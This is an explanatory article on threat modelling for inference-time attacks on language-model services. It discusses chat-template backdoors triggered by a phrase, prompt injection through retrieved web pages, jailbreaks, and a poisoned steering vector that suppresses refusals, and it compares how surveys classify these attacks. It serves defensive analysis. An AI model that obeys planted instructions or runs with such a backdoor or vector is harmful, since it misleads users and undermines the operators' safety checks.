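# Threat modelling for inference-time attacks on large language model systems, including activation steering

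## How a language model runs and what a threat model contains

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is and writes text one small piece at a time. Companies build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants on such models. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, means writing down in advance what a system's defenders want to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can access and know, and what the attacker wants. Inference time is when a trained model processes requests and produces output, as opposed to when it is being trained.

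Inference time needs its own analysis because an attacker can change a model's behavior at that stage without altering the trained model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten lines of the small formatting program that ships with many downloadable models. The altered program added hidden instructions when a user's message contained a chosen trigger phrase, and otherwise behaved normally. With the trigger present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, they measured no drop. The effect held across eighteen models. An audit of the training data and trained parameters would not have detected the tampering.

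The damage also depends on the system around the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. An agent is a model that can call tools and act on the results.

### The path of one request

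Suppose a customer types a question about a late refund into a shop's help assistant. The application gathers the message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It may also fetch the refund policy from a document store. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an input safeguard at this point, which filters or limits requests before they go further.

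The chat template, the formatting program from the experiment above, next turns the list of messages into a single string with markers for system, user and assistant. The markers are needed because a language model processes one flat sequence and has no built-in mechanism for distinguishing speakers. The template runs on every request. A safeguard that screens only the customer's message does not cover text that the template adds.

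*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection in databases (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). If somebody has planted a command in the refund policy, the model receives it in the same flat sequence as the developer's instructions. An attack that gets a model or application to treat attacker-controlled text as instructions is called prompt injection.

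A tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

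After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Cui and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens:

p(v₀, v₁, …, v_T) = p(v₀) × ∏ p(v_t | v₀, …, v_{t−1}), with t running from 1 to T.

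The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early token changes the probabilities of all later ones. This is why some attacks aim only to make the answer begin with a word of agreement.

A setting determines how the software picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely one. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2, so the least likely token comes up nearly twice as often. An answer that a model almost never gives under one setting may turn up regularly under another, even with the same weights and prompt.

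Serving software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, usually in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole sequence for every new token. Some servers also reuse these results across requests that begin with the same text. The cache is derived from people's conversations and used in later computation, so it also needs protection.

Finally, an output filter may block or revise the text before the application displays it. In an agent, the text may instead become a command that software executes without human review, and a filter built to catch offensive language helps little there.

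### Weights, hidden states and access

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They stay the same from request to request, and every user of a given copy shares them. The model computes hidden states afresh for each sequence, and anything not cached is discarded once the answer is complete. This matters for defence because a checksum on the weight file will detect changes to the file, but not changes that exist only while the model is running.

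Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches it to predict tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of good examples teaches it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts it towards answers that people prefer. Safety training uses these later stages to make the model refuse harmful requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights and takes effect through the hidden states on each request, not through a separate set of rules. This tendency has gaps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can handle uncommon languages or encodings that their safety training barely covered. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent.

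Steering means trying to change a model's behaviour by changing its hidden states while it runs, but not its weights. It can make the model more cautious or less likely to refuse requests.

Who can do this depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the copy controls every step described above, including whether there is an output filter. A customer of a model behind an API (a programming interface to a hosted service) sends requests and gets text back. Vassilev and colleagues note that some services also let customers set the temperature, bias the scores of particular tokens or receive probabilities along with the text. Each of these options gives an attacker slightly more control or information, but none lets the customer write to hidden states.

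Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, expected attacks that manipulate activations to come mostly from insiders or state-level actors, because such attacks need access to the model's internals. That still seems right for closed models, but it is far too narrow for open-weight models, since anyone with suitable hardware can have that access.

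### The parts of a threat model

Verma and colleagues define a threat model as the vulnerabilities a model is being evaluated for, together with the actions and information available to the attacker. In practice, it helps to split this into the assets at risk and the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. The template attack is a good example to work through because Fogel and colleagues are unusually explicit about its threat model.

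The assets are the correctness of the model's answers and, where the model drives an agent, the credentials and code within the agent's reach. The attacker wants wrong answers, planted links or a hijacked agent whenever the trigger appears. The only access the attacker needs is the ability to publish a file on a public model hub. Fogel and colleagues specify that the attacker cannot alter the weights, touch the training data or control the victim's servers. The attacker needs little knowledge, because anyone can extract the template from the downloaded file, and needs only standard open-source tools. The victim is assumed to be a developer who downloads the file and trusts the template inside it.

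The list of things the attacker cannot do is the part most worth copying, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a proposed defence blocks the attack or only blocks a stronger attacker than the one being discussed.

Vassilev and colleagues separate an attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge, which are easily confused. Capabilities include query access, control of outside documents and control of the model. Knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the system) through grey-box to black-box (little or none). If a company runs a well-known open-weight model behind its own website, an attacker can study the identical weights at home but can only send prompts to the company's copy. The attacker has nearly white-box knowledge but only query access, and so cannot steer the company's model. Villa and colleagues formalise the adversary with settings for seeing the model,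 supplying input at inference and tampering with training data. Steering requires a further capability, the ability to write to the computation while it runs.

An attacker's resources include skill, tools, time and money. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates an attack's complexity as high if it requires specialised methods or deep knowledge of the model, and as low if one simple prompt is enough. These ratings are useful for sorting attacks, but they become outdated when someone publishes a tool that automates a difficult attack, because later attackers then need much less skill.

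A threat model also has to say what counts as harm. Four security objectives cover most of the ground, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give versions of them for language model systems:

- **Confidentiality** means preventing unauthorised disclosure of things like system prompts, credentials and company documents.
- **Integrity** means keeping the model's behaviour, its retrieved context, its outputs and the arguments it passes to tools correct.
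- **Availability** means keeping the service usable, including against attackers who run up its computing bill.
- **Privacy** concerns the people behind the data: whether the system leaks one user's information to another, or exposes memorised personal details from training.

Sources define these categories differently. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues puts confidentiality under "privacy", following what it describes as the convention in machine learning, and adds a category for misuse, where an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) includes misuse under integrity, on the grounds that a jailbreak affects how the model responds even if the model file is unchanged. That works when an outsider interferes with someone else's service, but it fits poorly when a person steers their own downloaded copy, because the operator gets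 the behaviour they asked for and the harm falls on third parties. NIST's separate misuse category handles that case better.

### Two meanings of "inference attack"

In machine learning, inference means running a trained model, and Villa and colleagues use "inference attack" for any attack during live interaction with a deployed model. In privacy research, however, an inference attack is one that deduces facts about the training data. Membership inference, for example, is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, which could be damaging to reveal if the set came from a clinic. Property inference is an attempt to deduce facts about the training data as a whole.

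The two meanings overlap in membership inference, which Vassilev and colleagues list among deployment-time attacks because the attacker carries it out by querying a finished model. Steering a model into compliance fits only the first meaning, since it does not involve deducing anything about anyone's data. "Inference-time attack" is therefore the less ambiguous term for attacks at the moment of use.

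In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) define inference-time attacks more narrowly, as attacks through the model's input interface that need no access to weights. Taken literally, this excludes steering by whoever runs the model, although their classification has a column for attacks on model internals and includes some methods that partly require such access. The definition affects how to interpret their count of 2,521 distinct attack groups, collected from 932 papers. None of the six public benchmarks they checked had a standardised test for the model-internals column, so a good score on those benchmarks is no evidence about steering.

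### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it achieves its stated goal. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, marks each response as a success or a failure. This rate needs to be compared with the rate when there is no attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much can go wrong in measuring it.

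Repeated attempts are the easiest way to inflate an attack's success rate. If a request has probability p of succeeding on one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. In one real comparison, researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival, but they had sampled 392 responses per request for their own method and only one for the rival.

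Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without a jailbreak, as a baseline. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests, sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported success rates of 88% for its best jailbreak on that model and 31% for the unmodified requests with one try each. The studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent effect could have come from trying many times.

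Judges make mistakes too, and equal accuracy does not make them fair. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. In one of the paper's examples two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the errors fall in different directions: the figures imply that the judge wrongly passes 30% of failures on one system and 16% on the other. Garbled output is a known source of such false successes, and since pushing hidden states too far can also garble a model's text, experiments on steering need the same check.

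An attack success rate also depends on whether the test requests are actually prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten political prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be plainly allowed. A model that answers the two allowed prompts does not breach the policy, but the earlier study's rate would count both answers as successful attacks.

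## Dividing the system's life into phases

A threat model for inference time must separate attacks that happen while the model runs from those that belong to other phases of the system's life. Researchers draw this boundary differently, so an attack listed under training in one survey can appear under inference in another. Surveys also tend to list defences under the same headings as attacks. A team that reads only a survey's inference chapter may therefore miss an attack that could affect its running service.

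### An example service

A hypothetical company sells a writing assistant. It has downloaded an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and runs it on rented hardware. When a question needs recent information, the assistant fetches web pages and puts their text into the prompt. Outside developers can build on the assistant through an API and set sampling options such as temperature. The service gets 10,000 requests a day, of which 50 are harmful, meaning the model should refuse them.

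The company also wants important terms to appear in bold, and one of its engineers has found a steering vector for this on a public model hub. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the serving software adds to hidden states to push the model towards some behaviour. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, a plausible length for a model of this size, takes up about 8 kilobytes. The vector is so small that the company could easily treat it as a setting rather than as a serious download like the weights.

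An attacker might influence the system through any of the service's entry points: a user's message, a web page, a developer's sampling options, the rented machine or either of the two downloads.

### What the dividing lines follow

According to Verma and colleagues, surveys before 2024 mostly classified attacks either by the kind of harm, such as hate speech or privacy leakage, or by the attacker's method, such as manual or automatic. Classifying by harm helps a policymaker more than an engineer who is looking for the point of failure.

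Verma and colleagues instead sorted attacks by entry point and ordered the entry points by the access an attacker needs. The list starts with text typed into an application, followed by API settings, stored embeddings (lists of numbers that represent documents for search) and stand-in models that the attacker can study. Retrieved documents and other material in the prompt are next, then the model's weights and activations, and finally the training process. A separate category covers systems built from several models and tools.

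In their diagram, this order also runs backwards through the model's life. Entry points that need little access, such as the application's input, come late, and those that need a lot, such as the training data, come early. The two orders agree for most attacks. Steering is an exception because it needs deep access to the model but happens while the model is computing its answer.

Some attacks need different access at different times. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data, but anyone who knows the trigger phrase can later set it off by typing it. Verma and colleagues classify an attack by the highest level of access it requires in either planning or execution, so the backdoor counts as a training-time attack even though the harm appears at inference time. This rule keeps defenders from mistaking a demanding attack for an easy one, but the people who run the service can no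 longer tell from the label when they would see the attack.

Other surveys divide attacks by time, at least in name. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, use three phases: training, inference and service deployment. They also call the last group "Availability & Integrity attacks", which describes what the attacks damage, not when they happen. That group includes denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system or makes it too expensive to run. A denial-of-service attack on a language model happens while the model is processing requests, so it is an inference-time attack in the ordinary sense.

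*A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same three phases and sorts 17 vulnerabilities by the phase in which each one arises. It describes deployment as the final stage, when a developer integrates the model into an application, but also says that the inference phase begins once the model is deployed. At the example service, deployment and inference both go on all day. In practice, the survey's inference phase covers weaknesses in how a model responds to prompts and its deployment phase covers weaknesses in the software around it, so the division between them is by component.

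Hashemi Natanzi and Tang are more open about mixing the two. Their 2026 survey has eight stages, which they describe as security boundaries as well as steps in time:

1. data collection and curation
2. pretraining
3. post-training alignment
4. packaging and supply chain
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting and inference
7. tool and agent execution
8. deployment and maintenance

Threat models divide a system's life into stages because a defender learns very little from a word such as "poisoning" alone. An attacker can poison training data, a document store, a tool's description or an assistant's memory, and each requires a different cleanup.

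Villa and colleagues treat phase as one of several separate properties of an attack, rather than using a single sequence. Phase has only two values, learning and inference. The other properties are the attack vector (the way in, unrelated to steering vectors), the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's source and the attack's persistence. The source can be a user, a third party or the supply chain. Persistence is whether the effect ends with one session or continues afterwards.

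### What each scheme puts at inference time

Two surveys can use the name "inference" for categories that have almost nothing in common. Xu and Parhi's inference phase covers attacks that manipulate the model's input, mainly jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the catalogue by Verma and colleagues, inference-time attacks are those by people who have the model's weights, including steering and some interference with the tokeniser and with decoding, the step that picks each token. Ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injection have their own categories in that catalogue. Iyer and colleagues' definition is much closer to Xu and Parhi's, because it covers only attacks through the input interface.

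The web pages that the example service retrieves are a good test of the other boundaries. Suppose an attacker edits a page so that the assistant will fetch it and repeat a false answer. Verma and colleagues would call this an infusion attack, their term for harmful material that enters the model's context from outside. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would put it under retrieval and memory. Xu and Parhi discuss an attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, in their training phase, although it involves no training. The attacker adds text to the documents that a retrieval system searches, and the system fetches that text when a user asks a question the attacker has targeted.

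The likely reason is that Xu and Parhi treat data poisoning and backdoors as one family and put all of it under training. The same chapter covers ICLAttack, which plants misleading worked examples in the prompt and, as they explain, requires no fine-tuning. An engineer at the example service would have to know this in advance, because the phase names give no reason to look under training for an attack that arrives in a web page.

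Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's "prompting and inference" stage covers only part of what happens at inference time. It includes direct prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and made-up answers. Retrieval and tool use are separate stages, even though an assistant may retrieve a page and call a tool within a few seconds while handling one request. Resource exhaustion appears both under prompting, as a threat from users, and under deployment and maintenance, where operators would set quotas. A team concerned with inference time therefore has to read at least four of the eight stages, which is more work but separates problems that need different fixes.

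De Maio and colleagues' inference phase is also broader because it includes failures that need no attacker. Its main entries include hallucination, in which a model produces false or invented statements, and model misuse. Of the papers they selected, they count 39 on inference, 18 on training and 10 on deployment. These counts describe research attention under selection rules that favoured peer-reviewed work and gave extra room to topics earlier surveys had neglected, so they do not show which phase is most dangerous. Deployment has the fewest papers, but it would include the flaws in how a company like the one in the example connects the model to web pages and other people's files.

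Villa and colleagues compare six kinds of attack in a table. The four inference-time attacks (prompt injection, jailbreaks, data exfiltration and membership inference) all enter through prompts and have transient effects. The two learning-phase attacks, data poisoning and backdoors, enter through data and persist. The framework has separate columns for vector, phase and persistence, but for these six attacks, any one of those values determines the other two.

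Real systems don't divide so neatly into phases. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe attacks that store a malicious instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, where it can influence later sessions. Such an attack enters through text, happens at inference time and persists. Separate columns are the right way to record this combination, even if none of the six examples needs them.

### Where steering appears

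Verma and colleagues place steering in two different phases in the same paper. In their section on the attack surface, they call manipulating activations or corrupting the tokeniser an "online training time attack", as opposed to an offline attack, in which the adversary poisons training data or alters the training algorithm. In their catalogue of attacks, they list activation engineering (another name for steering) and some attacks on the tokeniser under inference-time attacks.

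The order of the diagram probably explains the mismatch. It groups access to the weights with access to the training process, early in the model's life. Steering needs access to the weights, so the diagram places it among the training attacks, even though it happens while the model is answering requests.

The catalogue has the better classification, and it includes a usable test. According to Verma and colleagues, an inference-time attack changes only the forward pass, the computation that runs from the input tokens to the scores for the next token. A training-time attack also involves the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight during training. An attack that adds a vector to the hidden states changes only the forward pass, so under this test it is an inference-time attack.

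They also define inference-time attackers as people who have the weights but lack the computing power to fine-tune them. This is less convincing. A wealthy attacker might choose steering because it leaves the weight file untouched. The attack would work the same way, so an attacker's computing power belongs in the description of the attacker.

Surveys differ most in how they classify the Trojan Activation Attack, which Wang and Shu published in 2023. It adds a malicious steering vector to a model's hidden states. Verma and colleagues list it as an inference-time attack, while Xu and Parhi list it in the training phase, among "weight-based" backdoors, which they define by direct changes to a model's weights and internal parameters. But Xu and Parhi also correctly explain that the attack does not modify the parameters and that the vector takes effect during inference, which contradicts the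 heading they put it under.

This misclassification matters because it points defenders towards the wrong checks. Someone who believes that the attack changes the weights might check only the weight file, which would be intact.

The two defences that Xu and Parhi report for this attack also belong to different phases. Before starting the service, a company can check that the model comes with no additional files. While the model runs, the company can watch the intermediate layers for unauthorised changes. Neither defence suits the example service as it stands, because the company has deliberately installed an additional file and authorised it to change the hidden states.

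Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not name activation steering anywhere in their survey, including its table of stages. Their nearest entry is the malicious adapter, in the packaging stage. An adapter is a small set of separately trained weights attached to a model, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that it can change behaviour without modifying the base weights. A steering vector can do this too, so a careful reader could extend the warning to vectors, but a team working through the table line by line would have no prompt to do so.

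Many organisations start from a standard or a public list instead of an academic survey. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues dates from March 2025. NIST posted a corrected file that April and noted a further error in June. An entry updated in May 2026 in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition. The entry describes the taxonomy as covering types of machine learning, the life cycle stage of an attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Stage is only one of several things to record, as in the framework by Villa and colleagues.

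MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. Verma and colleagues described its 2023 version as a set of 14 attack strategies, presented mainly from a security researcher's point of view. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate the 2025 OWASP list as covering retrieval, agents, privacy, supply chains and defences, and as covering the lifecycle only in part. They give it no mark for evaluation. They give NIST full marks for the lifecycle and privacy and partial marks for retrieval, agents and the supply chain. (They also rate their own survey as covering every column in the table, so the ratings are best read as a rough guide.)

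They checked their survey against the OWASP, MITRE and NIST taxonomies and still had no entry for steering. This is weak evidence that steering is not prominent in those documents, and it does not show that any current edition omits it. MITRE and OWASP revise their lists, so a company that relies on one should search the edition it uses for activation steering and for third-party model files. If neither appears, it should add the threat itself.

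### Filing a poisoned steering vector

Suppose the bold-formatting vector is malicious. Its publisher made it in March on a private copy of the same open-weight model and added a second component that steers the model away from refusing harmful requests. The publisher uploaded it to the hub in April. The company's engineer installed it in May, saw the bold text appear as promised and tested nothing else. Since then, the serving software has added the vector to the hidden states on every request.

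| Scheme | Where the poisoned vector goes | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Inference-time attack in the catalogue; online training-time attack in the attack-surface section | The publisher never reaches the company's servers |
| Xu and Parhi | Training phase, weight-based backdoor, following their treatment of the Trojan Activation Attack | Nobody trains the model, and its weights do not change |
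| De Maio and colleagues | Most naturally deployment, as a flaw in how the company integrates outside files | The harm appears in the model's answers |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Packaging and supply chain, by analogy with a malicious adapter | The vector takes effect on every request |
| Villa and colleagues | Inference phase, with no matching attack vector | The way in |

The filing rule from Verma and colleagues does not settle the matter without some interpretation. Making the vector requires access to a model's weights and activations, which the publisher has only for a private copy. Verma and colleagues assign a low level of access to attackers who use a stand-in model to search for text that will fool a hosted one. By that reasoning, making the poisoned vector would also need little access.

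Execution is different because it requires writing to the hidden states of the company's own model, which the company's software does on the publisher's behalf. The rule classifies the case as an inference-time attack because execution needs this access. But the rule is based on how much access an attack needs, not on who provides it. Here the victim provides it, so the attack is far easier than the classification implies.

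How the publisher made the vector could also change the case's category. If the publisher averaged hidden states recorded from forward passes, the case fits the inference-time category. If the publisher used backward passes to search for an effective vector, the case starts to resemble the gradient-based attacks that Verma and colleagues put under training time. The company would receive the same kind of file and have the same problem either way.

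Villa and colleagues' framework includes only two attack vectors, training data and prompts. It therefore does not cover an attack that uses a file to change a model's hidden states, although they expect it to capture attacks not yet invented.

The poisoned vector is also hard to classify in the persistence column. There, transient attacks are limited to one interaction or session, while persistent attacks are long-lasting and target the model's parameters and internal state. The poisoned vector has been in place for months and alters the internal state on each request, but it never alters the parameters. "Persistent" is the more useful answer for the company because the effect will not go away by itself.

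The publisher of the vector is hard to classify for a similar reason. This is plainly a supply-chain attack in everyday language, but Villa and colleagues define a supply-chain adversary as someone who has access to the training data and tries to poison it. Their third-party adversary poisons data sources that the application uses. The publisher does neither. Both definitions need only a small extension to cover any file that the service loads.

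The axes in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues are easier to fill in because they separate the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capabilities. The publisher knows the model's weights completely, since anyone can download them, but can only supply one file and wait for somebody to install it. A label such as "white-box attack" would describe the publisher's knowledge but greatly overstate the publisher's capability.

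### Choosing a division

For a company that runs a model, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight stages are the best starting point among these schemes, even though they lack an entry for steering. Their main advantage is that each stage corresponds roughly to people who can act on the threats in it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that different teams are often responsible for defences, including data engineers, model trainers, application developers and security staff. At the example service, one person approves downloads, another maintains retrieval and a third monitors the running system. A three-phase scheme would put most of their work under one or two headings.

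The separate packaging stage is particularly useful for the poisoned vector, because installation is the company's best chance to stop it. But the controls listed for that stage are not enough. One of them, a digital signature, shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it will still be valid if the publisher poisoned the vector before signing it. Although the attack belongs under packaging, the company also has to test for it at inference time, by running the model with the vector switched on and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety tests after every adapter update, and the same practice makes sense for vectors.

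An attack's phase is also a poor guide to how far it reaches. Although a jailbreak typed by one user and a poisoned vector both take effect at inference time, the jailbreak affects that user's conversation, while the vector affects all 10,000 daily requests, including those from people unaware of the problem.

In an invented example, the model wrongly answers 1 of the day's 50 harmful requests without the vector and 20 with it. Harmful answers would rise from 30 to 600 in a 30-day month, even though no user had tried anything new. If the model refuses only harmful requests, its overall refusal rate would fall from 0.49% to 0.30%, a change that an operator watching only that rate could easily miss.

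A more useful record has separate entries for when the attacker prepares the attack, how it enters the system, when it takes effect and how long it lasts. The table applies this to the example service. The altered chat template is the one Fogel and colleagues tested.

| Attack | When the attacker prepares it | How it enters | When it takes effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak typed by a user | Before or during the conversation | User's message | While the model answers that user | The conversation ends |
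| Command hidden in a web page | Before the request | Retrieval | When the assistant fetches the page | The page changes or the company blocks it |
| Sampling options chosen to weaken refusals | Before the request | Developer API | While the software picks tokens | The company restricts the options |
| Altered chat template | Before the company downloads the model | Model download | When a message contains the trigger | The company replaces the template |
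| Poisoned steering vector | Before the company downloads the vector | Vector file | On every request that uses the vector | The company removes the vector |

All five attacks take effect at inference time, so the phase label would be identical in every row. The company can use the column for how the attack enters to decide where to put a check, and the last column to see what a repair involves. For example, blocking an abusive user doesn't fix a bad template, and reinstalling the original weights doesn't remove the vector if the serving software loads the same file again when it restarts.

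The table leaves out who the attacker is and what they can access, which determine whether a row is a realistic threat to this company. It also needs updating when the service changes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that operators should treat every model update as a security-relevant event. Steering vectors are a specific reason to do so, because each one is computed from the hidden states of a particular model. If the company replaces that model and keeps the vector, even a benign bold-formatting vector may push the new model in a direction that nobody has tested.

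## Deciding who the attacker is and what they can reach

The poisoned vector is a realistic threat to the example service only if someone could put such a file on its server and has a reason to. The same test applies to every other attack on the company's list. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker, ranging from a user who can only send prompts to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings. One of the seven tampers with training data, which mostly happens before the inference phase. They leave out customers of a hosted steering service, the owner of the hardware and anyone who holds a private copy of the weights, all of whom matter for steering.

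The table adds these people and puts the attackers in rough order of access.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Answers to their own messages | Their own messages |
| Author of content the system reads | Nothing, unless they also use the assistant | The text of their own pages |
| Developer with API options | Answers, and token probabilities if the company returns them | Prompts and sampling options |
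| Customer of a hosted steering service | Answers and some information about hidden states | Hidden states, within the provider's limits |
| Supplier of vectors or adapters | Their own copy of the model, but not the company's traffic | The contents of a file that the company loads |
| Operator or insider | Logs, prompts, settings and perhaps the weights | Prompts, filters, loaded files and perhaps hidden states |
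| Co-tenant on the hardware | Their own work, plus anything that leaks from other people's | The load on the machine and, in a few designs, other users' answers |
| Host of the hardware | Potentially everything in memory | Potentially everything in memory |
| Holder of the weights | Every number in their own copy | Everything in their own copy, but nothing in the company's |

The order is rough because access varies both in how deep it goes and in whose copy of the model it reaches. Someone who supplies a steering vector to a company may have no account with it, yet can affect every answer the company sends.

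### People who supply text

A chat user can add a message to the prompt but cannot edit the rest of it. Verma and colleagues regard this as the widest attack surface, since anyone can type a message. Their examples include a hostile journalist who wants the model to state something false. Other users want prohibited content or want to run up the company's computing bill. At the example service, someone who sends one of the day's 50 harmful requests might reword it until the model answers. This is a jailbreak rather than steering, because the new wording changes the hidden states only through the model's ordinary computation.

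Someone who writes content that a model reads can harm people they never meet. nccdavid (2024) explains in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that if a model summarises forum threads, one commenter can write a post that makes it misbehave for everybody who asks for a summary. The motive may be purely commercial. For example, a software vendor could publish a page with hidden text that tells customers' writing assistants to praise its product in comparison articles. nccdavid recommends treating the model as a potential attacker and denying it access to any resource that the people whose text it reads shouldn't have. This limits the damage a planted command can do, but it won't stop the assistant from praising the product.

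### Customers who get more than a text box

A developer who builds on the assistant can automate thousands of attempts and choose the sampling options. Verma and colleagues note that this takes some programming skill, which rules out some casual attackers but few determined ones. The developer might want to resell answers the model would normally refuse to give, or to copy the model's behaviour into a rival product. At the example service, a developer might test combinations of sampling options until the model refuses less often, then build an app around the best combination.

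A customer of a hosted steering service has much more unusual access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, launched a steering service called Ember for two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ember's customers worked with features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as conciseness. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a customer with an API key could search for features, change them, see which ones were active and save the result as a variant of the model. The customer effectively had limited write access to hidden states, without access to the weight file or the server.

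Goodfire regarded this as a risk. Its safety page describes removing features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. Goodfire also promoted steering as a defence, in which software detects a jailbreak and turns up a feature linked to refusal. It would be dangerous if customers could also turn that feature down, so a provider has to decide which features customers can adjust and in which direction.

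The example service does not sell steering, but it could easily add it. Suppose it gives developers a slider that makes the assistant more agreeable by adding a vector to the model's activations. A developer who wants prohibited answers might find that turning the slider to its maximum also makes the model less likely to refuse.

Few companies seem to sell this kind of access in 2026. Ember appears to have closed, so it is a better example of what a steering service can offer than of what customers can buy now. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents its newer product, Silico, as a platform for understanding and debugging models, with access by request. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives a price of $1,000 a month per seat for enterprise customers. Such a platform is aimed at teams developing their own models, who usually control the weights already.

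Rotascale advertises ready-made and custom steering vectors through an API and claims that its product works with any model provider. This can't be literally true of steering hidden states, because an ordinary API doesn't let an outside company write to them. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a project by Ramp that lets users steer a hosted copy of Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. After a smaller model proved unstable, Ramp tried 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths. The project is a playground for exploring steering, so it isn't evidence that companies are buying steering for their own products.

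The software engineer Goedecke wrote in May 2026 that ordinary API customers could not steer leading closed models. Only OpenAI, for instance, could identify or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5. He also thinks that the large laboratories have little use for steering as a product feature because they can train a model to behave as they want. For most hosted models, a threat model written in 2026 can therefore leave out the API customer who steers activations, as long as someone checks again when the provider adds controls.

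### Suppliers, insiders and hardware hosts

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expect people who supply adapters or model updates to weaken safety training or hide triggers. A supplier of steering vectors could have the same aims. The publisher of the bold-formatting vector might want the assistant to produce prohibited material for anyone, or might just want to embarrass the company.

This publisher's one serious handicap is having to design the vector without seeing the company's system prompt, filters or logs. But Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that one attacker can combine several roles. The publisher could open an ordinary account and test whether the assistant still refuses harmful requests. If it doesn't, the publisher can exploit the weakness as a chat user.

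Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an insider who can reach logs, prompts, stored data, model versions and deployment settings, and who might steal data, make unsafe policy changes or prevent the company from restoring an earlier version. An insider can also do harm with good intentions. An engineer at the example service who thinks the assistant refuses too many reasonable requests could add a steering vector to make it more helpful, without asking anyone to review the change.

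Co-tenants are other customers whose work shares the same hardware. Their most likely goals are to learn something about the company's users or to slow its service down. One request can also change the answers to others in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In work by Hayes and colleagues, cited by Verma and colleagues, a malicious request changed the answers to harmless requests in the same batch because the specialised parts could accept only a limited number of tokens. An ordinary user could attempt this if the server grouped their request with other people's. The example service would be exposed only if its model and serving software worked this way.

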